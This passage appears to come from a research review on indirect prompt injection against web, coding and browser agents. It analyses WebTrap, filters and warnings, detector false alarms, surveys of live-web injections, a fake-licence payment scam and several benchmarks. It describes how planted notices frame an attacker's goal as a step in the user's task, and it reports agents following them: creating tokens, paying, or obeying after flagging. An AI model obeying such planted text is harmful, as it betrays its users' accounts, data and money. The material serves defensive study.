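|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install and build the project | Configuration file | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
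| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when they asked it to fix a bug, although the malicious code was in a test file both times. Running the tests executes that file, whereas an agent fixing a bug may never need to run it. The intervals treat the 480 or so runs for each request as independent, but those runs come from the same 20 projects, so the real uncertainty is greater. The gap is large enough that the conclusion probably still holds.

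The request also affected how the agent interpreted what it read. Among agents that had read the poisoned file, 51.3% of those running tests then triggered the attack and 11.3% warned the user, compared with 26.4% and 35.7% of those building the project. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent inspects a configuration file but treats a test file as something to execute. The two requests used different files, so part of the difference may come from the files themselves.

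The wording of the request mattered less. The odds of a successful attack were 0.71 times as high with very short, vague requests as with ordinary ones (95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. In one passage, they say that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned file. In a case study, an agent given a terse request made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the malicious test. The case study fits the other figures better, because agents with short requests were no more likely to read the poisoned file or to warn the user. The researchers chose these request styles because they stood out in a preliminary test on part of the same benchmark, so an interval that barely excludes 1 is weak evidence.

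These results don't measure page grounding, because a coding agent that runs a malicious test has not been persuaded by planted text. They do show that any test of page grounding has to include the user's request. An agent has good reason to carry out a README's commands if the user asked it to install the project, but not if the user only asked for a summary of the README.

### An experiment that would isolate page grounding

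A direct test would keep everything about a planted notice constant except its references to the page. On the museum's site, researchers could use the harmless detour to the café menu and write three versions of the same visitor's comment:

- **Grounded:** the comment gives its reason using the page's real title and link names.
- **Mismatched:** the comment gives the same reason with equally specific details from another museum's page.
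- **Generic:** the comment gives the same reason without naming any page details.

All three versions of the injection would have the same length, tone, position and destination, and would make the same claim that the detour is necessary. The mismatched version controls for the effect of specific detail, but an agent might reject it because the details are wrong. Comparing the other two versions with the generic one would show whether correct details help or incorrect ones merely hurt. Researchers would randomly assign the versions to fresh runs on every page and compare results page by page.

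The researchers would then repeat the test with and without the official tone that WebTrap uses, with and without knowledge of the user's exact question, and at several navigation depths. If the borrowed details matter mostly on short tasks, which WebTrap's results leave possible, their effect should shrink as the path gets longer. The most informative measure would be whether the agent opens the café menu, since the borrowed details should matter most when the agent decides whether to believe the notice. The researchers should also record whether the agent still answers the user's question.

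Such a test needs many more runs than WebTrap's 24 GitLab cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each version needs about

n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 runs per version, and a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90. With 24 runs per version, the test could reliably detect only a rise of about 35 points. Comparing versions on the same pages could reduce these numbers, but repeated runs on one page are not independent and should not count as separate pages.

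A generic injection is harder to write for a README, because any installation step already fits the document's subject. Researchers could compare two equally direct injections that tell the agent to open an unrelated, harmless file, one naming the project's real files and one naming none of them. In half the tests the user would ask the agent to install the project, and in the other half the user would ask for a summary. If the real file names made a difference only when the user asked for a summary, they would matter mainly when the user's request had not already given the agent a reason to follow the README.

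## Can a filter remove planted text and leave the task doable?

If a filter can remove a planted notice and leave enough of the page for the agent to do its task, a defender doesn't need to know which words in the notice persuade the agent. Liu and colleagues tried five defences against WebTrap, three that add warnings to the agent's input and two that remove text from it.

### Warnings and filters on long GitLab tasks

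The system-prompt warning is a single instruction to ignore injected content and focus on the user's task. The warning at every step repeats similar instructions in the user's message and in every tool result. The goal reminder follows each tool result with a command to ignore planted instructions and a statement that only the user's original task is trustworthy.

The goal reminder comes from *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024), which adapts a common attack for defense. In that attack, the attacker tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions and then gives it new ones. The defender places the same kind of command after the untrusted text, to cancel whatever the attacker planted there, and then repeats the user's request.

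The two filters are gated segment removal, which splits up only flagged pages, and direct segment removal, which splits up every page.

Liu and colleagues ran each of the 24 long GitLab cases three times with each defence. A case counts in a column below if at least one of its three runs had that result.

| Defence | Attacker's goal completed | Attacker's goal started | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
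| None | 91.67% | 95.83% | 91.67% |
| System-prompt warning | 37.50% | 91.67% | 87.50% |
| Warning at every step | 16.67% | 91.67% | 70.83% |
| Goal reminder | 20.83% | 100.00% | 87.50% |
| Gated segment removal | 12.50% | 58.33% | 70.83% |
| Direct segment removal | 4.17% | 37.50% | 79.17% |

The warnings hardly changed how often agents started on the attacker's goal, but they greatly reduced how often agents finished it. According to Liu and colleagues, warnings don't work well because WebTrap presents the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task. That fits the high rate of starts, since an agent reminded to do the user's task can still follow a notice that seems to help with it. It doesn't explain why so few agents finished. Following the last notice means doing something conspicuous, such as creating an access token, and the warnings may take effect only then. Liu and colleagues don't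 report at which step the agents gave up.

The filters also reduced the number of starts. They had up to three chances to interrupt WebTrap, which did much worse in the ablation when any one of its notices was missing.

### The verdict that defences fail

In Liu and colleagues' GitLab results, direct removal cut the number of cases with a completed attack from 22 to 1, while the number with a completed user task fell from 22 to 19. The 95% Wilson intervals for those user-task rates, 74% to 98% and 60% to 91%, overlap heavily, so the loss of three cases could be chance. For direct removal, these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that existing defences can lower the attack's success "only by severely sacrificing system usability".

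The undefended agent also makes a poor standard of usability. Its 91.67% includes cases in which it carried out the attacker's goal and then answered the user. A defender wants to know how often the agent completes the user's task and nothing else. Liu and colleagues don't give that number for defended agents, but their single-run results put limits on it. If the agent completes the user's task in U of n runs and the attacker's goal in A of them, the number S in which it completes only the user's task satisfies

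max(0, U − A) ≤ S ≤ min(U, n − A)

The table applies this to the 24 GitLab cases. It uses single runs because, with three attempts, the two successes might come from different runs.

| Defence | User's task completed (U) | Attacker's goal completed (A) | Only the user's task completed (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 16 | 2 to 8 |
| System-prompt warning | 14 | 7 | 7 to 14 |
| Warning at every step | 14 | 3 | 11 to 14 |
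| Goal reminder | 12 | 3 | 9 to 12 |
| Gated segment removal | 12 | 1 | 11 to 12 |
| Direct segment removal | 14 | 1 | 13 to 14 |

The agent did only what the user wanted in at most 8 cases without a defence and in at least 13 with direct removal. Even on the least favourable reading of the results, every defence except the system-prompt warning beat having none. But Liu and colleagues are right that no defence restored normal operation, since the undefended agent completed 23 of the 24 tasks on a clean site.

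### Folders and README files

The filters did far worse on files. These are the results for the 20 file cases, again counting the best of three runs.

| Defence | Attacker's goal completed | Attacker's goal started | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 70% | 60% |
| System-prompt warning | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Warning at every step | 0% | 10% | 45% |
| Goal reminder | 5% | 100% | 50% |
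| Gated segment removal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct segment removal | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With each filter, the agent answered the user's question in none of 60 runs. The system-prompt warning was the only defence that raised the number of completed user tasks. Oddly, agents started on the attacker's goal more often with two of the warnings than without them. A language model judges this partly from the agent's reasoning, so it may have counted runs in which the agent only discussed the planted text.

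Liu and colleagues don't show what the filters deleted. The likeliest explanation is that they removed text the agent needed to navigate. WebTrap takes its wording from the path, the file list and the README, which are all the agent has to navigate by. The attack also puts its opening notice in the folder where the agent starts, so every run began with a tampered observation. If the filter deleted the list of subfolders along with the notice, the agent couldn't tell where to go next. A software fault is also possible, since runs with errors count as failures.

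Segment removal did no such harm in its original tests, where Chen and colleagues used it on passages for question answering. But they also found that detectors raise more false alarms on less fluent text. Llama 3 8B, prompted to detect injections but not trained to do so, wrongly flagged 2.55% of clean passages from a set of well-edited articles. It flagged 76.11% in a set built from raw web text, which is full of fragments and layout markers but still closer to ordinary prose than a folder listing is.

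A better detector would still have trouble with READMEs, because the text that carries an attack can be the text the user wants the agent to follow. Kao and colleagues' README benchmark puts the planted instructions in the requirements or setup section, where readers expect commands and are likely to carry them out. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes requests to follow a project's README step by step. In one of these tasks, the attack succeeds if the agent runs the setup script without first reading its code. The README's instruction to run the script is an ordinary installation step, so a filter that deleted it to block the attack would also stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

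Filters can also flag clean documents that contain instruction-like wording. The combined defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrieved texts, mostly material such as technical documentation that describes system commands.

On GitHub, an instruction's wording may not be enough to show whether it is an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that a project may configure its own agent by telling it to skip an issue, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. The study also distinguishes READMEs, which maintainers write and visitors' agents read, from issues, which anyone can write and the maintainers' own agents read. It predicts that attacks will concentrate in issues. A filter could therefore be stricter with issues than with READMEs, but it would need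 to know where the text came from, for example through an origin label.

### The clean run that WebTrap's tests lack

An agent may complete fewer user tasks because the filter deleted useful text or because the attack diverted the agent. To tell these causes apart, researchers also need to run the filter on a site with no planted text. Liu and colleagues report such runs only for the undefended agent.

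| Best of three runs | Long GitLab: user tasks completed | Files: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Attacked, no defence | 22 of 24 | 12 of 20 |
| Attacked, direct removal | 19 of 24 | 0 of 20 |
| Clean, direct removal | Not reported | Not reported |

In the file tests, the filter almost certainly caused the lost tasks, because no agent behind it started on the attacker's goal. On GitLab, either the filter or the injections could have caused the five lost tasks. Agents still started on the attacker's goal in nine of the cases with direct removal, and some of them may never have returned to the user's task.

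*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of filters for agents that call tools, notes that InjecAgent, the benchmark from which WebTrap takes its file attacks, does not measure utility, so a detector that blocks its attacks may also be blocking the user's work. The same study finds that a filter that redacts aggressively can remove information the task needs.

The measured drop in completed clean tasks varies widely between defenses. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo benchmark result in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of clean tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that an agent behind the DataFilter filter completed 79.4% of clean AgentDojo tasks, a drop of about 2%.

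*WARD* (2026) provides the kind of measurement for web agents that WebTrap lacks. The paper compares agents' results on 802 WebArena tasks with and without a guard model, treating every page as clean. With an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the WebAgentGuard-8b guard raised false alarms on 11.55% of steps and lowered performance by 9.76%. The paper's own small guard, WARD-0.8b, raised false alarms on 0.20% of steps and lowered performance by 0.25%.

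A filter's false-alarm rate alone doesn't predict how much the filter will hurt the agent's performance. WebAgentGuard-8b flagged 24.51% of steps on the Reddit copy and 5.49% on the Wikipedia copy, yet performance fell by about 17% on both. A few false alarms at essential steps may lower performance as much as many false alarms elsewhere.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, about the length Liu and colleagues give for theirs, and the agent needs one particular segment at each step, such as the link to the next page. If a filter wrongly deletes a harmless segment with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, all 20 needed segments survive with probability

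(1 − f)^20

Gated removal carries this risk only on flagged pages. The last column below assumes that the gate flags exactly three pages, the most that WebTrap tampers with.

| False alarms per segment | All needed segments survive, direct | All needed segments survive, gated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Direct removal would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%, or one harmless segment in 390, to keep all the needed segments in 95% of tasks. Some published detectors come close. Wang and colleagues report that their WebSentinel filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean comments, up to 1.0% of clean forms and 1.9% of clean messages. In their tests on the same kinds of segment, an older detector, DataSentinel, flagged 49.9% of the clean comments.

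The calculation is pessimistic because an agent can often recover from a missing link by going back or taking another route. But it also assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic, since a detector that wrongly flags one folder listing will probably flag the next. With independent errors at a 5% rate, about a third of runs should succeed, so the 60 failures in WebTrap's file tests look more like one mistake that the filter repeated in every run.

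On GitLab, the arithmetic predicts that the gated filter will preserve more user tasks than the direct one. Liu and colleagues instead found that the gated filter preserved 17 cases and the direct one 19 over three runs, and 12 and 14 in single runs. A difference of two cases is too small to mean much, but the result is no evidence that false alarms caused most of the task failures there.

### A detector that was also the agent

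Liu and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, as both agent and detector to keep the system uniform, so a notice that exploits a weakness in that model may both mislead the agent and escape detection. The detector was also a prompted general-purpose model, and Chen and colleagues' trained detectors did much better than such models.

In the BrowseSafe++ tests, Zhang and colleagues used a version of this model, DeepSeek V3.1, as a detector. It flagged 12.18% of clean pages in accessibility-tree form, and its accuracy on an equal mix of clean and tampered pages implies that it missed about 31% of the tampered ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would have about a 93% chance of flagging at least one page in a task with 20 clean pages. Their own trained detector, which flagged 5.77% of clean pages, would still have about a 70% chance.

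WebTrap's figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the best available filter would do against this attack. It might do better, because a trained detector makes fewer mistakes on familiar material, or worse, because Liu and colleagues didn't let the attacker revise the notices to get past the filter.

### The number of judgements

Direct removal requires more judgements because it checks every segment of every page. If each page has 30 segments, a 20-page task requires 20 × 30 = 600 judgements. Gated removal judges each page once and checks the segments only on pages it flags, so it requires 20 + 30k judgements if it flags k pages.

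| Pages flagged by the gate | Gated judgements | Direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 600 |
| Three tampered pages | 110 | 600 |
| Three tampered pages and two clean ones | 170 | 600 |
| All 20 | 620 | 600 |

The gated filter loses its advantage only if its first check flags every page. It would also delete fewer harmless segments. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the direct filter would delete about 12 per task, while the gated filter would delete fewer than two if it flagged three pages. However, the gated filter lets through all the planted text on any page that its first check misses.

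These counts don't convert directly into dollar costs, because judging a whole page involves reading more text than judging one sentence. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 pages with frontier models at $18.95 to $180.61. At those rates, screening each page of a 20-page task once would cost about $0.38 to $3.61. Their small trained detector would screen the same 20 pages for less than half a cent.

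Judging each segment in context takes more computation. If the detector reads the surrounding page along with every segment, it reads the same page up to 30 times. When Wang and colleagues left the pages untrimmed, processing them used 11 times as many tokens and took six times as long, without improving detection.

### Whether the filter should know the user's request

A filter's designer also has to choose what else the detector reads when it checks a suspicious sentence, such as the planted comment that links the museum's late evening to the café's timetable.

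| What the detector receives | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The comment | Commands, pressure or requests for private data | Whether the details match the page |
| The comment and the page | Whether the title, closing time and link are real, and whether the page already links to the opening hours | Whether the user needs the café menu |
| The comment, the page and the user's question | Whether the user asked about the café | Whether the late evening really depends on the café |

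Checking a comment against the rest of the page helps little when the comment borrows from that page, and its accurate details may even make it look legitimate. WebSentinel's detector doesn't receive the user's request. To limit false alarms, its instructions treat a neutrally worded segment as clean if it suits the page's purpose, on the grounds that an agent can ignore it. The café comment would probably pass as clean. WebTrap's published samples might not, because they tell the agent it must do the attacker's task first, and the detector looks for that kind of pressure.

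WebTrap depends on the claim that a detour is necessary. A detector that sees the user's question can check that claim against the page, but the page may not contain the answer. If the museum's page doesn't say when the late evening takes place, the detector has no more evidence than the agent does. It also reads the question and the planted claim together, so the claim can mislead it in the same way. A detector that doesn't see the question can't be persuaded that the detour serves the user, but it also can't notice that the detour is pointless.

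A third option is to check the agent's next action instead of the text. Liu and colleagues' step-by-step judge does this, but they used it only to score intermediate success. In single runs without a defence, it flagged 23 of the 24 GitLab cases. The agent completed the attacker's goal in 16 of the 24, so the judge missed at most one of those 16.

The same check before each action might have blocked most of these attacks, but they were easy to detect because an agent browsing a travel site had no reason to enter a GitLab area. Liu and colleagues don't report the check's false-alarm rate on clean runs, and the odd results in the file tests suggest that it may flag too much. If it wrongly stopped an agent on even 2% of steps, about a third of 20-step tasks would be interrupted.

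## Do the laboratory results hold on live sites and with current agents?

WebTrap's simulated sites give an attacker advantages that few real sites offer, including up to three places to plant text along the user's route and a visible link to a copy of GitLab or Reddit. The operator of a real travel site has no reason to link to visitors' code repositories, and an agent that reached one could do little unless its user was logged in.

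Liu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their environments don't cover the variety of real websites, the login procedures or the monitoring systems that companies run in production, and they expect different permission systems to change the results. These omissions mostly favour the attacker. But the tests favour the agent in one respect, because the attacker never rewrites a notice that fails.

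### WebTrap on other models of 2025

Most of WebTrap's results come from one model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. Liu and colleagues also ran the attack on four other models and changed nothing else.

| Model | Attacker's goal started | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.00% | 50.00% | 45.83% |
| Kimi K2 | 79.17% | 75.00% | 79.17% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 91.67% | 91.67% | 91.67% |
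| Qwen3-235B | 100.00% | 91.67% | 66.67% |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 24, the size of each GitLab test set, but Liu and colleagues don't say whether the figures are for single runs or the best of three. On the long tasks, DeepSeek completed the attacker's goal 66.67% of the time in single runs and 91.67% with three attempts. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B were therefore more vulnerable than DeepSeek if their figures are for single runs, or about equally vulnerable if they are for the best of three.

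Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest rate of completed attacks, but it started on the attacker's goal in every case. It also completed fewer than half of the user's tasks, so it may have failed to finish the attacks because it struggled with long tasks. WASP reported the same pattern in older agents. Developers have since replaced all four models with newer versions, so the table is best read as a record of how agents behaved in 2025.

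### Injections on live pages

Prompt injections are rare on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues searched part of an October 2025 web archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. Those pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, although job boards, web hosts and shops had higher rates even among fairly popular sites. Many injections also last, since 65.8% of the affected pages that another archive had saved a year earlier already contained one.

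These figures are a lower bound because the search didn't cover pages behind a login and would miss a site that shows planted text only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections in their full collection by purpose. Some injections have more than one.

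| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

Almost none of the injections here have goals like WebTrap's, such as creating an access token or emailing out a private file. Most of the disruptive ones are instructions to output nonsense, which would spoil a scraper's data but give the attacker no access to anyone's account.

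Khodayari and colleagues did not count how many injections refer to the content of their page, but nearly all of them look generic. About 99% order the model to drop its current task, and 43% add language commonly used to bypass a model's safety rules. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, accounts for 3,504 injections and would read the same on any page. The template that comes closest to using its page's content presents the page as the authority on a named topic. It accounts for 541 injections, all on one host, and even it opens with a command to disregard earlier instructions. The search looked for stock phrases, which partly explains why it found so few injections that draw on their page's content.

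### How the format of a page changes the effect

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether these real injections work. They chose 100 at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the raw server response with its headers, and a snapshot, which is a structured summary of the rendered page similar to an accessibility tree. The researchers read all 5,200 answers to see whether the model had followed the injection.

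Some runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. The last column leaves those runs out.

| Page format | Model followed the injection | Run failed | Followed, among runs that did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Plain text remains the riskiest format after this correction, with small models following 8.0% of the injections in it. According to the researchers, HTML and snapshots preserve clues that the planted words are hidden or sit outside the main content, while in plain text those words look like any others on the page.

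That explanation is less reassuring about page grounding. If any visitor can see a planted comment, the agent can't identify it by a hidden position in the page. The agent could still tell from the page's structure that the text is in a comment section, but honest advice from other visitors appears there too.

In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. The commercial models did best overall, following 0.6% of injections and flagging 25.1%. These results concern summaries, so they don't show how often the same text would make a browsing agent click or pay.

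### Fake sites that present a payment as a necessary step

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns whose planted text does suit its page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents were more likely to find their sites. They hid the instructions from human visitors by moving them off the screen or placing them in data meant for machines.

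One site imitated the documentation of a Python library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site.

The fake licence key is close to WebTrap's central idea, since it presents the attacker's goal as a step the user's task requires. It is not page grounding in Liu and colleagues' sense, because the attackers wrote both the documentation and the instruction and had no original page to borrow from. A defence that labels text by author would also struggle here, because everything on the site has the same hostile author.

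Zscaler tested its own agent on both sites with 26 models. Four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did so when the researchers supplied the genuine site as a reference. Outside such a test, an agent seldom has a trusted copy of the site it is visiting.

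Nobody has shown that the scam earned money from agents. According to SC Media, the wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the attackers kept the price low to stay within the spending limits that users set for agents. We also can't estimate what share of malicious sites use this approach from two campaigns chosen by a security vendor.

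### Browser agents in a working shop

Wang and colleagues' StakeBench tested agents that are closer to real products than WebTrap's, but still on a sandboxed site. It ran NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a working copy of an online shop. Attackers could write only what a reviewer or seller can write, and they succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

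The software around the model affected these results as much as the model did. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised attack success by 26.92 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by only 0.86 points in BrowserUse. A model's score in one agent therefore doesn't reliably predict its safety in another.

Wang and colleagues also varied how closely the attacker's goal matched the user's request. In these tests, the user wanted to buy a product and the planted text promoted something else.

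| Attacker's goal | Success, BrowserUse | Success, NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy another product of the same kind | 70.83% | 79.17% |
| Buy a product of a different kind | 30.56% | 27.78% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.56% | 27.78% |

This agrees with Patlan and colleagues' finding that their attacks worked better when linked to the user's task. But a shopping agent has some freedom to choose among similar products, so it may accept a substitute as a reasonable answer to the request without treating the planted text as an instruction.

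In a smaller test of how consistency with the page affects an attack, the researchers kept a malicious review unchanged and varied the star rating next to it. The attack succeeded against GPT-5 55.56% of the time with a negative rating that matched the review's tone, and 19.44% of the time with a contradictory one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 86.11% of the time with either rating. A visible mismatch can therefore make the attack less effective against some models, which suggests that attackers benefit from avoiding one. The test had no version without a rating, so it doesn't show whether a matching rating works better than none. The result also offers little help to defenders, since whoever writes a review chooses its rating.

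Better navigation could make agents easier to attack. One set of purchase attacks succeeded against BrowserUse in 70.8% of runs that began on the shop's homepage and 97.2% of runs that began at the planted text. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to runs that failed before the agent reached the text, and conclude that the rates they measured are a lower bound for more capable agents. That conclusion would hold only if newer models were as easy to persuade once they reached the text.

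### An agent with live accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that handles files, messages and web pages for its user. They installed it on a server with real test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and gave it access to a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. The attacks had five goals, such as forwarding a summary of private emails, switching off the firewall or transferring money. An attack counted as a success only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the goal.

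The five models date from early 2026.

| Where the agent met the text | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Linked code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
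| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks were undisguised requests, and they worked every time. Zhao and colleagues inspected the software and found that OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model in the user's role, even if the sender had never connected to the agent. Everything else the agent read arrived as tool output. Of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, 18 succeeded, and 15 of those were in group chats. In the other 154 cases, three attacks succeeded against it and 35 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mislabelling the source of messages thus did more harm to Claude Opus 4.6 than any choice of wording.

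The attacks were much less effective on web pages. When the agent fetched a public tutorial as reference material, four of the five models resisted all 50 attacks. Some attacks were disguised as ordinary content, for instance by putting the attacker's goal at the end of a normal checklist or inventing a record of earlier approvals. But Zhao and colleagues reused ten templates across emails, files and web pages, so they didn't test text written to fit a particular page. The same templates worked far better in a local to-do file, where an agent normally finds tasks.

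Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each action before the agent carries it out. One layer searches incoming text for known attack patterns, and a second applies fixed rules to each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex with this defence in place. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, it blocked one of 899 tool calls and sent eight to a person for review. It disrupted ordinary work much less than WebTrap's filters did, but the researchers wrote some of the rules for the attacks in their benchmark and don't claim that the protection is general.

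### The newest models

Recent models resist most prepared attacks, but in the BrowseSafe++ tests they gave way far more often to an attacker who could keep revising the text. According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes adaptive attacks on coding, computer use and browser use. It also uses Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark drawn from a public competition with 1.8 million submitted attacks. The benchmark's creators keep most of it private to limit misuse and stop developers from tuning models to it, so outsiders can't check how many of the attacks borrow details from a page. Adaptive attackers respond to what the agent does, so they may start borrowing from the page if that works, but an adaptive test doesn't require it.

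### Training against notices in the page's style

Developers could also train agents on planted text that looks like part of the page. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. The agent practised on pages simulated by a second language model, called a world model, which predicted the next page after each action. An attacker model could request one notice per task, and the world model wrote it into the next page in that page's style. The world model softened or dropped requests that no real page author could carry out.

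The training had two stages. In the first, which contained no attacks, another model invented tasks and earned the most when the agent solved about half of them. In the second, the attacker model learned to make the agent fail. Its reward for a proposed notice was

R = ( Σ cᵢ bᵢ vᵢ ) / ( Σ cᵢ ) − λ (n − 1) / P

Here cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the task in clean run i. The researchers then replayed that run with the notice added. In the replay, bᵢ is 1 if the agent failed, and vᵢ is 1 if the notice appeared on the page. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes repetition, where n is the number of similar notices among the P valid proposals. If the agent completed three clean runs and a notice turned two of them into failures, the attacker would earn 2/3 before the penalty. It earned nothing for tasks that the agent failed without the notice.

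Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent on 150 form-filling tasks, against the attackers from training and against Kimi-K3, a larger model not used in training. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed.

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After the first stage | 79.33% | 54.34% | Not tested |
| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

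Against Kimi-K3, training raised completion by 7.72 percentage points, but the agent still failed more than two thirds of its tasks. Each of these two figures averages only two runs, with a standard deviation of about three points. Against the attackers used in training, about two thirds of the total gain came in the first stage, before the agent had seen any planted text. An agent that is better at filling in forms may simply be harder to mislead. An untrained 9-billion-parameter model from the same family did about as well under attack, at 56.96%.

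Hashmi and colleagues measured whether the agent completed the user's task, not whether the attacker achieved its goal. An agent that obeyed a notice and then finished its form, the outcome WebTrap aims for, could therefore count as a success. Some failures may not involve persuasion, because the world model sometimes removed a button the task needed when it added the notice.

The agent also scored higher in simulation than in a real browser. On the same 150 tasks without attacks, the untrained agent completed 74.89% on simulated pages, as judged by a language model, and 25.56% in a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form. The first stage of training raised the browser figure to 44.44%, so the skills from that stage did carry over. The researchers did not run the agent from the second stage in a real browser, and none of their browser tests included planted text.
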